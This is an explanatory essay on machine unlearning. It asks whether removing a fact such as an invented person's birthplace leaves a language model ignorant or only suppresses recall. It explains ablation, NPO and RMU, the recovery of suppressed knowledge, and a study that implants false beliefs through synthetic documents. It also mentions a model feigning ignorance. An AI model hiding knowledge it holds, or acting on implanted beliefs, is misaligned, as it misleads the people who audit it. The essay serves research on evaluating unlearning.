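# Does removing a fact from a language model make it ignorant, or only unable to recall the fact?

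## What it means to remove a fact from a language model

Machine unlearning means training a finished AI model further so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Developers use it when they want to remove information from a model, such as a private person's details or instructions for making a pathogen. After unlearning, a language model that used to answer a question correctly no longer does. Researchers disagree about what has changed inside the model. Some think the edited model is ignorant, meaning that it lacks the fact and is uncertain about the answer but can still reason about the question. Others think the fact is still in the model and the edit only prevents the model from expressing it. Both accounts predict a wrong answer, so asking the same question again cannot show which is right.

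### How a model gives a fact

A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs again. If the model has learned a fact, it assigns a high probability to the right continuation.

James Frida Zhu, a native of Shanghai, is an invented person. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) made up a population of such people, generated their biographies from templates and trained small models on them. The models could learn Zhu's birthplace only from these biographies, and they could not infer it from other facts about Zhu because the researchers drew every attribute at random. Given the text "James Frida Zhu is a native of", a model that has learned the biography might assign Shanghai a probability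 of 0.9. A model that was never trained on text about Zhu can do no better than assign each city a probability based on how common it is as a birthplace. With 200 equally likely cities, the number in the similar data set of *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025), that probability is 0.005.

Researchers mostly work with the natural logarithm of these probabilities, called the log-probability and measured in nats. The model that has learned the fact about Zhu gives Shanghai about −0.1 nats, and the model that hasn't gives it −5.3. Logarithms also make very small probabilities easier to tell apart. One in a million, for example, is −13.8 nats. Zucchet and colleagues use the second model's score as a "no knowledge baseline", the best average score a model can get if it has learned how common the cities are but nothing about individuals. Any model that beats this baseline must have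 learned something about particular people.

The model calculates the probabilities using its weights and activations. The weights, of which a large model has billions, are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. The activations are numbers the model computes afresh for each text as the text passes through a stack of layers. Drawing on earlier work, Zucchet and colleagues describe how these layers retrieve a fact. Attention is the mechanism that carries information from one position in the text to another. In the first layer, it combines "James", "Frida" and "Zhu" into a single representation at the position of "Zhu". The feed-forward parts of the following layers then work much like a lookup table that takes the name and returns Zhu's attributes. The final attention layer selects the birthplace, because the text contains "native of", and makes it available for the prediction.

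An edit could break this route at any point. If it scrambles the name or stops the final attention layer from fetching the birthplace, the model gets the question wrong even though the lookup table still holds Shanghai.

In the same experiments, the models first learned how common each city was, then stayed at the no-knowledge baseline for a long time before learning who came from where. This suggests that fully removing Zhu's birthplace would mean returning the model to that baseline for Zhu alone, and for every phrasing of the question. Zucchet and colleagues tested their models on wordings held back from training because they define knowledge as stored information independent of the form in which the model encountered it. By that definition, a model that fails to complete "is a native of" but still correctly completes "was born in" still has the fact.

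### Three senses of ablation

Ablation means disabling or deleting part of a system to see what it did. On the O'Reilly podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*, the Anthropic researcher Emmanuel Ameisen compared it to studying how a mouse works. He described turning off part of a model and checking whether the model stops doing the thing being studied. People use the word for three rather different operations on language models.

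The most literal method is to switch off neurons, the single units that make up a layer, usually by setting their output to zero while the model runs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and that there is no reason to think it is neutral for the model. Other researchers therefore substitute the neuron's average output, its output on a different text, or whatever constant harms the model least. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found single neurons in the open model Qwen2.5-7B that respond to one person or thing. Suppressing such a neuron wiped out the model's recall for that entity and left its recall for others intact. But for most entities, activating a single neuron was enough to make the model recall the right facts, even when the text never mentioned the entity. These neurons are mainly in early layers, and they seem to trigger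 recall of the facts rather than store them. If the model had such a neuron for Zhu, silencing it would stop the model from recalling Shanghai but would not delete the fact.

Picking the right neurons is also difficult. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), zeroing the "knowledge neurons" that an earlier method identified raised the probability of the correct answer in 17 of 20 prompts, by as much as 24 percentage points.

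A second operation erases a concept from the activations. Concepts often spread over many neurons, so researchers look for a direction rather than a single neuron. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example with three neurons. Their average activations over many contexts about cats are 0.8, 0 and 0.35, and the line from zero to that point is the cat direction. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed such directions from BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They trained a simple classifier to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. They then set the activations to zero along the directions the classifier relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until no classifier did better than guessing the most common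 label.

Without fine-grained part-of-speech information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 12%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 56%, so a good part of the damage came from removing that many directions, regardless of what they encoded. A classifier could identify the start of a phrase from the activations with 85% accuracy, yet erasing that information did not hurt word prediction. A model can therefore contain information that it does not use at that point, which complicates any audit that relies on classifiers. The erasure was also less complete than it seemed. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on a rival method, reported that after 20 rounds of the procedure, part of speech could still be predicted more accurately than by always guessing the most common class. The procedure also leaves the weights unchanged, so running the model without the intervention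 restores the information.

Further training, or unlearning, does change the weights, and it is what people mean by removing a fact for good. The developer splits the training data into a forget set, here Zhu's biographies, and a retain set, everything else. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines the task as finding a model whose output probabilities are as close as possible to those of a model retrained without the forget set. For Zhu and 200 equally likely cities, that means lowering the probability of Shanghai to about 0.005 and leaving the probabilities for everyone else's birthplace unchanged. Retraining from scratch would achieve this, but it is usually too expensive for a large model. Developers therefore have no retrained model to match, and they use cheaper methods that train toward a different target.

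### How the common methods work

Gradient ascent is training in reverse. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to raise the log-probability of the next token in each text. Gradient ascent adjusts them to lower it for a text such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai", in the hope of undoing the steps that taught the fact. But a log-probability has no lower limit, and nothing in the procedure makes it stop at −5.3. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, for a simple classifier, the updates stay about as large after the answer's probability has fallen to nearly zero, so the weights keep changing. They then tried the method on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors. The model's behaviour on the forget set briefly moved towards that of a retrained model. Then its general abilities dropped to zero and it produced gibberish, an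 outcome they call catastrophic collapse.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is the same group's fix. It minimises (2/β)·log(1 + rᵝ), where r is the current probability of Shanghai divided by its probability in the original model, and β is a setting the developer chooses. The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ), a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as Shanghai becomes less likely. With β at 1, the factor is about 0.02 once Shanghai has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability. Zhang and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that collapse comes exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent, and on TOFU they could make a model forget half of the data with reasonable results. Training with NPO still pushes the probability of Shanghai towards zero, because the loss is lowest when r is zero.

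Representation misdirection (RMU) targets the model's activations rather than its answer. The method comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a project on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The developer picks a layer and one fixed random direction. Training pushes the layer's activations on forget-set text towards a scaled copy of that direction, and a penalty keeps the activations on other text close to those of the original model. In Zhu's case, the later layers would then receive much the same meaningless signal whatever the biography contains. Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, found that this lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it produces and leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. RMU's inventors wrote that, since it alters only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge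 more than unlearns it".

Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by what their designers intend. They count gradient ascent and NPO as removal, and RMU as suppression, in which the model may still encode the data. Methods intended to remove data don't necessarily do so, and the survey reviews signs that they often only suppress it. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) reached that conclusion in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* for facts they had unlearned across five languages.

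### The claim and its premises

In *Unlearning as Ablation* (August 2025), the independent researcher Robert Yang proposes making a model ignorant on purpose to test whether language models generate new scientific knowledge or remix fragments they have memorised. This is hard to tell with an ordinary model, because a proof it writes may come straight from its training data. Yang would make a model unlearn a known result, then ask it to derive the result again from basic axioms and tools. The model would also have to unlearn the supporting lemmas, paraphrases and chains of inference, because a model can often rebuild a forgotten fact from related ones, as *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) also stresses.

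This design works only if the model has really lost the result. Yang would check this by asking questions in other wordings, running classifiers on the activations in the manner of Elazar and colleagues, and trying to recover the knowledge with prompts or a little retraining. A model that passes these checks is supposed to be a "genuine epistemic blank slate". Yang labels the work a position paper and reports no experiments, so the paper does not show that a model can meet this standard. One technique Yang suggests for meeting it is gradient ascent.

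The full claim about the edited model contains three premises, and each of them could fail while the others hold:

1. The information is gone. No means of recovery that the test allows for can get Shanghai back out of the weights.
2. What replaces it is uncertainty. The model spreads its probability over the cities as a model would that had never read about Zhu.
3. The ability to reason survives. Given the right premises, the model can still work its way to an answer.

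A model's uncertainty doesn't show whether it still stores a fact. After unlearning Zhu's birthplace, a model could name Cairo with 95% confidence even though Shanghai may be gone from its weights altogether. Another might assign equal probability to all 200 cities because noise is masking a fact it still stores. Zhu's birthplace also can't be used to test reasoning, because nothing else in Zhu's biography implies Shanghai. Such a test needs facts that follow from other facts, such as theorems. Yang would begin with mathematics and algorithms because a proof checker or a set of test cases can verify those answers automatically.

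Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, wanted to train a classifier to recognise when a model is likely to be wrong. They needed examples of an unsure model, but had only easy questions, which their models answered confidently. They used gradient ascent to make the models unlearn these questions, expecting this to increase epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from lacking information. Classifiers trained on the altered models gave better-calibrated confidence estimates for the original models on hard questions. But the researchers deliberately kept the changes small and did not try to erase the knowledge fully. Their method relies on something that resembles uncertainty, so it can work even if the information is still in the model.

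A test of discovery like Yang's works only if the information is gone and the model's reasoning is intact. The same is true of a forecasting test, in which a developer removes the outcome of a past event and asks the model to predict it. The forecasting test also requires the model to have the right level of uncertainty, because if unlearning makes it give the true outcome a far lower probability than an uninformed forecaster would, its forecasts will look worse than they should.

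Privacy requires that the data itself be gone. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and Ren and colleagues note that complying with such laws may require strong guarantees of removal. For harmful knowledge, they think suppressing the output may be enough. That is plausible while a company controls access to the model, but once the weights are public, anyone can retrain them, so the suppression must also withstand retraining.

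## Ignorance, uncertainty and the inability to answer

A person who gives a wrong answer may, like an edited model, lack the information or be unable to retrieve it. Philosophers have argued about which of these conditions count as ignorance, and psychologists have developed ways to distinguish a lost memory from an inaccessible one. Their work helps define ignorance in a model, although human memory is only partly comparable.

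### Six states behind a wrong answer

In the simplest case, the model lacks the information. Nothing in its weights links Zhu to Shanghai more strongly than to any other city, so it can only guess.

Suspended judgement is an attitude to the question. Someone who has considered where Zhu was born and remains undecided has suspended judgement.

A model with a false belief treats the wrong city as the answer and relies on it in other tasks. If asked to plan Zhu's trip home, it would book a flight to Cairo.

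Failed recall means the weights store the answer, Shanghai, but the model doesn't retrieve it when asked, much as a person can be unable to think of a name and then remember it an hour later.

When a model refuses a question or deliberately answers it falsely, it retrieves the correct answer but withholds it. For example, it may decline to share personal details or name the wrong city.

Disrupted processing is damage to the computations that handle the question. The model may no longer represent the name properly, or may have trouble with birthplaces in general. Representation misdirection, which steers activations in a meaningless direction, could easily cause this.

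These states can overlap. A model can treat Cairo as the answer while its weights still hold Shanghai, and a model without the information can also be undecided. But the states lead to different expectations, especially about how the model will respond to hints. Suppose that 10 of the 200 equally likely cities are in China, and the prompt now mentions that Zhu was born in China. A model with no information about Zhu should raise the probability of Shanghai from 0.005 to 0.1, the same as for the other nine Chinese cities. If the probability of Shanghai rises far above 0.1, the hint has brought out information that the weights already held.

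| State | What the model writes | Probability of Shanghai | Effect of the hint "in China" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | A guess, or an admission that it doesn't know | About 0.005 | Rises to about 0.1, like the other Chinese cities |
| Suspended judgement | "I don't know", also when asked directly about Shanghai | No fixed value, but no city comes close to 1 | Still undecided, among fewer cities |
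| False belief | The same wrong city under many wordings | Low, because another city has most of the probability | Defends the wrong city, or drops it and guesses |
| Failed recall | Wrong or vague answers that vary with the wording | Low for some wordings, higher for others | Rises well above 0.1 |
| Refusal or pretence | A refusal, or a false answer | Low at the start of the reply, perhaps high after the words "Zhu was born in" | Little change; permission to answer may do more |
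| Disrupted processing | Odd or incoherent text, with errors on related questions | Erratic, with some probability on words that aren't cities | Little change, even if the prompt states the birthplace |

The table describes clean cases, but if recall fails so badly that none of the hints works, the result looks the same as absence of the fact. Disrupted processing is easier to detect. A tester can write "Zhu was born in Shanghai" in the prompt and ask where Zhu was born. An ignorant model can read the answer from the prompt, but a badly damaged one may fail to.

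### Lack of knowledge or lack of true belief

Most philosophers have taken ignorance to be lack of knowledge. Le Morvan (2013), in *Why the Standard View of Ignorance Prevails*, defends that position against Rik Peels, who takes ignorance to be lack of true belief. On either definition, a model can be ignorant and completely confident. If it were wrongly certain that Zhu came from Cairo, it would have no true belief about the birthplace, and therefore no knowledge of it.

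The two definitions differ on beliefs that happen to be true. Le Morvan imagines someone who trips in 1695, bumps his head and comes to believe Fermat's Last Theorem because of the brain damage. Mathematicians proved the theorem three centuries later. On Peels's view, the man is no longer ignorant that the theorem is true. Le Morvan finds this very implausible, because the man has no idea why the theorem is true and doesn't know that it is.

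Something similar could happen to an edited model. Suppose the edit wipes out Zhu's biography and leaves the model answering "Shanghai" when asked for the birthplace of anyone whose name it doesn't recognise. The model now gets Zhu's birthplace right, with confidence. It isn't ignorant by Peels's definition (if a model can have beliefs at all), but it is by Le Morvan's. A test that only counts correct answers would agree with Peels's definition and record that the model had remembered. To apply Le Morvan's definition, a tester would have to find out where the answer comes from, for example by asking about a few dozen invented names and checking whether the model answers "Shanghai" for those too.

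The definition a developer should want depends on the purpose of the edit. For privacy, Le Morvan's seems right, because a model that says every stranger lives in Shanghai reveals nothing about Zhu. For instructions on making a pathogen, Peels's is safer, because a correct protocol is dangerous even if the model arrived at it by luck.

Le Morvan also separates ignorance that a claim is true from ignorance of the claim itself. His two-year-old son can't know that 7 divides 21, because he doesn't understand the claim. Most adults who don't know whether some large number is prime do understand the question. Yang's proposed test, in which a model has to rediscover a theorem, requires the adults' kind of ignorance, because the model must still understand what the theorem states. If an edit ruined the model's grasp of prime numbers, the model would be ignorant of theorems about them in the same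 way as the child, and its failure to prove one would be uninformative.

*Ignorance and Inquiry* proposes a third definition, on which ignorance also involves an intellectual failing of inquiry. This definition fits edited models badly, because it is hard to see what inquiry a model failed to carry out if a developer removed the fact. But a developer who wants to know whether the fact is gone doesn't need to decide whether the model is at fault.

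### Lacking a belief without being undecided

Even someone who truly lacks a fact hasn't necessarily suspended judgement about it. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, points out that cavemen neither had a belief nor were agnostic about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson. They couldn't have understood the question. But understanding a question isn't enough to make someone agnostic. Few people have ever had a view on whether Charles de Gaulle walked along the Seine on 24 July 1967, but they haven't suspended judgement on it before they hear the question.

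Someone who has thought about a question without forming a belief hasn't necessarily suspended judgement either. Friedman imagines two readers who start to consider whether Friedman's mother served on the jury of a bank robbery trial in late 1970. The first sees that he has no evidence and suspends judgement. The second starts thinking it over but forgets about it when the plumber calls. Neither has a belief about the jury, but only the first is agnostic. Friedman concludes that suspending judgement requires an attitude that represents one's indecision. One candidate is the belief that one doesn't know which answer is true.

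Deleting Zhu's birthplace from a model would, at best, leave it like someone who has never heard the question. If a user then asks where Zhu was born, the model computes a probability for each city. An even spread doesn't by itself show that anything in the model represents the question as open, because a language model has to produce probabilities for the next token whatever the text, and it would produce a similar spread for any unfamiliar name. Nor does an uneven spread rule out that the model represents the question as open, since Friedman allows that someone who has suspended judgement may still lean towards one answer.

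Epistemic uncertainty is a weaker requirement because it needs only a spread of probabilities that would narrow if the model received the information. That could be enough for a forecasting test, but a model that is supposed to warn users about gaps in its knowledge needs something closer to Friedman's attitude.

Friedman leaves open that a blow to the head or an operation on the brain, rather than thinking, could make someone agnostic. By her account, then, a developer could in principle edit a model to make it suspend judgement about Zhu, but the edit would have to add something to the model as well as remove something. Training the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about Zhu might do this, or it might only teach the model the phrase.

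A reply to her, *Friedman on suspended judgment*, tentatively sets three conditions for suspending judgement: the person neither believes nor disbelieves the claim, believes this about herself, and intends to reach a judgement. Researchers can at least try to test whether a model tracks its own lack of a belief. An intention to reach a judgement is harder to ascribe to a system that stops computing once it finishes its reply.

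### Lost memories and unreachable ones

Psychologists studied hidden knowledge long before language models existed. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, distinguished available information, which memory still holds, from accessible information, which the person can retrieve at that moment. They read lists of words to 929 high-school students, naming the category before each group of words, as in "four-footed animals: cow, rat". Half of the students then wrote down the words on a blank sheet, and the other half on a sheet that listed the categories.

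On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, students who had the category names during the recall test recalled an average of 19.8 more words (126% more) than students with blank sheets. Everything before the test had been the same for both groups, so the students with blank sheets must have stored many words that they couldn't retrieve. They also recalled more words when they got the category names in a second test.

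A category name could also help someone guess, so Tulving and Pearlstone estimated how much guessing had contributed. On the list where the cues made the smallest reliable difference, students with cues wrote down 3.1 more words, right or wrong, than students without them. Using word-association norms, the researchers estimated that a guess would match a word on the list about 5% of the time. Guessing should therefore have added about 0.16 correct words, but the actual gain was 1.7. The hint about China needs the same correction, because naming the country helps even a model that knows nothing about Zhu to guess.

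Some memories leave a trace even when cues fail to bring them back. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and later relearned them. Relearning took about a third less time than the original learning after a day, and about a fifth less after a month. He called this savings. The method can detect a memory that the learner can't express at all, and researchers have adapted it to edited models. Its weakness is that relearning supplies the answer again, so researchers need to compare the result with how fast a complete beginner would learn.

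One way round this is to use a reminder that doesn't contain the answer. In *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering*, de Hoz, Martin and Morris (2004) trained rats to find an escape platform in a pool, then damaged part of each rat's hippocampus, after which tests detected no memory of the platform's location. They reminded the rats by putting a platform back in the pool, in a new place for some of them. The misplaced platform revived the memory of the original location as effectively as a correctly placed one did. They also established that the reminder procedure alone couldn't have taught the rats the location.

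Ordinary forgetting can be reversible too. *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* (O'Leary, Bruckner and colleagues, 2024) tested memory using mice's preference for exploring new objects. A day after seeing a pair of objects, mice spent more time with a new one, but after two weeks they showed no preference. The team had marked the brain cells active during the original learning with a protein that lets light switch them on. Three minutes of light just before the test restored the preference for the new object. A five-minute reminder with the original objects also restored it, whereas mice whose only experience of the objects was a five-minute session had no preference an hour later. That is the right control for whether the reminder simply taught the mice the objects again, but the reminded group had only five mice.

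Researchers have also used light to revive memories in mice with amnesia. They gave mice a shock in a box, then a drug that stops the brain from making new proteins. A day later, these mice froze much less in the box than untreated mice did. The cells that had been active during the shock also lacked the strengthened connections that usually go with a lasting memory. A researcher looking only at connection strength might have concluded that the memory was gone. But when the team switched those cells on with light, the amnesic mice froze as much as the untreated mice. The pattern of connections between cells had survived the drug and may have carried the memory. *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* (Gisquet-Verrier, 2022) disputes a related theory that forgetting weakens the connections between such cells and so makes them harder to reach.

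Brains and models differ in several ways that limit the comparison, though some of these differences make models easier to study. Testing an animal can change its memory, but a developer can run thousands of tests on identical copies of an edited model and compare the results with those from the model before the edit.

Failed recall is harder to interpret in a language model, mainly because unlearning trains the model to fail, whereas nobody trained the students in Toronto to fail when they saw a category name. A developer can include paraphrases and hints in that training. If an edited model doesn't respond to a hint, the fact may be gone, or the edit may have covered that hint as well. Researchers also have no equivalent of the light used in the mice, which relied on marking the relevant cells during learning. Many facts share the same weights in a language model, and there is usually no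 record of which weights Zhu's biography changed.

### Removal depends on the means of recovery

Three imaginary cases test the definitions further. In the first, a witness has seen a crime and sworn to keep it secret. The witness has the information, holds a true belief and knows what happened, so this isn't ignorance by any definition. Questioning may not reveal that knowledge, but the witness's behavior might, for example if they avoid a certain street or lock the door earlier than before. Similarly, a model that pretends not to know Zhu's birthplace could reveal that it does on tasks that depend on the birthplace without asking for it.

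The second case is a library whose catalogue has burnt. Every book is still on its shelf, but a reader has to search the shelves to find the one they want. This is failed recall, because the information is available but hardly accessible, in Tulving and Pearlstone's sense. How accessible it is depends on the reader's time and help, since a book in a large library that can't be found in an hour can be found in a year with a few assistants. It would also be odd to call the library knowledgeable before the fire and ignorant after it, because it stores information without having any attitude to it. Storing a fact therefore can't be the same as believing it.

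Finally, suppose that an edit encrypts Zhu's birthplace within the weights, and that finding the key takes a year of computation. A user with a chat window will never get the answer "Shanghai" from the model again, but a government with a data centre can recover it in a year, or sooner on faster machines. We can't say whether the edit removed the fact without specifying who is trying to recover it and what resources they have. "Removed" therefore needs to mean unrecoverable by a stated means, such as a thousand prompts, a classifier trained on the activations, or a day of retraining.

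Xu, Zhao and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (2020). Claude Shannon's classical measure of information ignores the cost of computing, so an encrypted message can count as fully informative about its contents even if nobody can break the code. Xu and colleagues instead fix a set V of predictors that an observer is able to use. They define the usable information that X carries about Y as

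I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve with X. The surprise at an outcome is its negative log-probability, in nats. To apply this to unlearning, let Y be the birthplaces of the people in the forget set and X whatever the observer can get from the model about them. If there are 200 equally likely cities, the best prediction without the model has an average surprise of 5.3 nats per person. If an observer limited to ordinary questions can do no better with the model, the usable information is zero. If an observer with a classifier can give the right city an average log-probability of −0.7, the usable information is 5.3 − 0.7 = 4.6 nats. The usable information in the same weights therefore depends on the observer. Unlike Shannon information, it can also increase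 through computation alone, such as decrypting the message.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) also define a model's knowledge in relative terms. They pair the correct answer with each plausible wrong one, score both, and measure how often the correct answer scores higher, averaged over different wordings of the question. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a classifier trained on its internal activations, and in the three models they studied, the classifier revealed more knowledge. They also require that the scoring method not be trained on the fact being tested, because a classifier that had learned Zhu's birthplace would make any model seem to know it.

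For Zhu, there are 199 wrong cities to compare with the correct answer, Shanghai. On average over many people like Zhu, an ignorant model should rank the correct city above about half of the wrong ones. A score of zero is suspicious because it means the model ranks Shanghai below every other city, so anyone who guesses that the edit pushed true answers down could find Shanghai at the bottom of the ranking.

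Developers have to decide which observer matters. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suppressed behaviour, weakened internal representations, and true forgetting, which it defines as equivalence to a model retrained without the data. Shankar and colleagues think suppressing the output is enough against someone who tries to get copyrighted text through ordinary queries, but that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, which none of the methods they reviewed achieves. This is a stricter standard than Ren and colleagues set for harmful knowledge, but Shankar and colleagues consider attackers who may have the model's weights.

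Claims about removing a theorem need even more care than claims about removing a birthplace, because a theorem follows from its axioms. If the model keeps the axioms, an observer with unlimited computation can always derive the theorem from them. Yang's test depends on this, so a claim of removal in that test has to rule out recovery from memory while leaving recovery by reasoning open. A list of allowed prompts and retraining budgets is not enough to separate the two.

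### Whether a model has anything beyond its dispositions

One objection to saying that the fact is "still there" comes from philosophers, most famously Daniel Dennett, who hold that to have a belief is to behave in ways that the belief predicts and explains, with no further inner sentence to find. On this view, an edited model that never produces "Shanghai" lacks the belief that Zhu was born there, as does a model that was never trained on the biography. Positing that the edited model still knows the fact would then introduce something unexplained without helping to explain its behavior.

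Someone who thinks that beliefs are dispositions can still distinguish a suppressed fact from a missing one, because dispositions include what a thing would do in conditions that haven't arisen. A sugar cube is soluble even if it stays dry. Suppose that two models give the same answers about Zhu today, but after a little retraining on other people's biographies, one names Shanghai and the other still guesses. The models had different dispositions before the retraining, but ordinary questions didn't reveal the difference.

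The objection is persuasive in the extreme case where two models respond alike to every prompt, hint, measurement and retraining that anyone could try, because it is hard to see what would make only one of them know the fact. It also counts against relying on activations alone, since Elazar and colleagues found information in BERT's activations that its predictions didn't depend on. If Zhu's birthplace could be read from the model's activations but never affected anything the model did, it would be a stretch to say that the model believed it. The information would still be there, though, and Zhu would have reason to complain, because anyone with the weights and a classifier could find it.

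### From deep belief to deep ignorance

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, applied this broad view of dispositions in experiments. They implanted false facts in language models and judged how deeply the models believed them by three criteria, which were generality, robustness and internal representation. Their most successful method trained a model on 40,000 generated documents that took the false fact for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They used it to teach one model that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. The criteria were made for beliefs, and each needs some changes before it can be applied to ignorance.

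Generality is whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. Slocum and colleagues had the cake model write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in bakery kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Training on documents generally changed such answers in line with the implanted fact, while direct edits to selected weights mostly did not. A test for ignorance should check that the removed fact no longer informs related answers. The edited model should be no better at giving the flight time from Zhu's birthplace to Tokyo, or the language Zhu's first teachers probably spoke, than it would be for a stranger. It should answer both questions correctly once a user tells it the birthplace, and if it can't, the edit has damaged more than the fact.

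To test how robust an implanted belief was, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer with what it actually believed. They also had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns. Most beliefs implanted through documents survived, except some that contradicted basic knowledge, but beliefs that came only from an instruction in the prompt often did not. An ignorant model should likewise have no hidden knowledge to reveal when a user tells it to stop pretending. But it should accept the missing fact when told it, whereas a model with a deep belief resists correction. A model that keeps rejecting Shanghai as Zhu's birthplace after reading the birth certificate has acquired a belief that Zhu was not born there.

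*Believe It or Not* also contains an example of a false belief alongside the true information. In one run, Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, mentioned that 350°F was common advice for baking a cake and then settled on the implanted figure of 450°F. Another model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A model edited to replace Shanghai with Cairo could also still have the right answer stored, so a confident wrong answer is poor evidence that the right one is gone.

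To examine internal representations, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. In most subject areas, the probes classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. This is reasonable evidence that the model believed the implanted claims, but ignorance would produce a different result. If a model were ignorant of Zhu's birthplace, a probe should give "Zhu was born in Shanghai" the same score as the same sentence with any other city.

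In a stricter test, *Believe It or Not* implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and searched for any direction in the activations that separated true from false. The probes correctly classified most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. The researchers caution that the model may not disbelieve the falsehoods even if a probe can separate them from the truths. For example, the documents they generated contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and a probe could be using traces of that difference.

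The same caution applies to an edited model. A probe might separate Zhu from people the model has never read about only because the edit changed how the model represents the name. That would reveal that someone had removed something about Zhu, which could itself be sensitive, but it wouldn't show that the model still contained Zhu's birthplace, Shanghai. A better probe would have to name the city, and do the same for people whose birthplaces were not in the probe's training data.

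## A never-taught model as the standard of ignorance

To judge whether an edited model responds as if it had never been trained on facts about Zhu, a tester needs to know how a model without that training responds. The usual comparison is with a never-taught model, which is trained in the same way on everything except the forget set. This is the retrained model in Ren and colleagues' definition of unlearning.

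### The definition and what follows from it

Researchers also use the word "unlearning" for weaker goals, such as making a model refuse certain questions. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for matching the never-taught model. Let D be the training data, F the forget set and R the rest of D. Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights, so the same data can produce many different models. The definition therefore compares distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if, for every D and every F within it,

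L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R), where Θ_R ~ Train(R).

Θ′ is the model after unlearning, Θ_R is a model trained from scratch on R, and L denotes the distribution of each. Methods for large models rarely make the two distributions match exactly, so most researchers settle for an approximate version, Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ. They choose the distance measure and the tolerance τ themselves.

A popular choice comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about the data it used. It has two tolerances, ε and δ, and requires for every set S of outcomes that

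Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ,

and that the same holds with Θ′ and Θ_R swapped. Suppose a never-taught model answers "Shanghai" with probability 0.005. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, the unlearned model has to give that answer with a probability between about 0.0045 and 0.0055. A model that says Shanghai once in a million tries fails, just like one that says it nine times out of ten. But if δ is 0.01, the one-in-a-million model passes, because the allowance is larger than the probability it is supposed to protect. A loose choice of distance can therefore hide the fact that an edit has pushed the answer too far down.

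The distance from a never-taught model can be measured in the weights or only in the model's behaviour on some set of prompts. The behavioural version is weaker because a model with Zhu's birthplace encrypted in its weights could match a never-taught model on every prompt.

The definition also covers everyone whose data stays in the training set. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) reported that many unlearning algorithms increased privacy leakage for a significant fraction of the retained examples.

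The definition's least comfortable consequence is that a model must also lose any ability it gained from the forget set, unless the never-taught model has that ability anyway. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who improves a model's mathematical ability by training it on worked solutions taken from a competitor's model without permission. Making the model unable to repeat those solutions would not be enough, because its general improvement came from the same data. They recommend testing such a model on new problems and comparing its score with the never-taught model's.

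The never-taught standard matters for Robert Yang's proposed discovery test, in which a model forgets a theorem and then tries to derive it. If the model learned a proof technique mainly from proofs of that theorem, a model never taught the theorem would lack the technique too. An edited model that matched it would be properly ignorant but also worse at reasoning. The test therefore needs theorems whose proof techniques appear elsewhere in the training data.

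The strict definition also changes how to classify the common methods. Ren and colleagues count gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, but Yoon and colleagues classify both as output suppression, because lowering an answer's probability doesn't in general produce a model like the never-taught one.

### Twelve cities

Testing whether the edited model is uncertain is simpler than comparing it with a never-taught model but can't replace that comparison, as a small example shows. Suppose Zhu could have been born in any of twelve cities, all equally common. An ignorant model gives each city a probability of 1/12. Entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, equals −Σ p·log₂ p. For this model it is log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, the maximum for twelve cities.

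A model whose developer has suppressed the answer might give Shanghai a probability of one in a million and divide the rest equally among the other eleven cities, about 0.091 each. Its entropy would be about log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, which is 97% of the maximum. The two models are therefore almost equally uncertain as measured by entropy.

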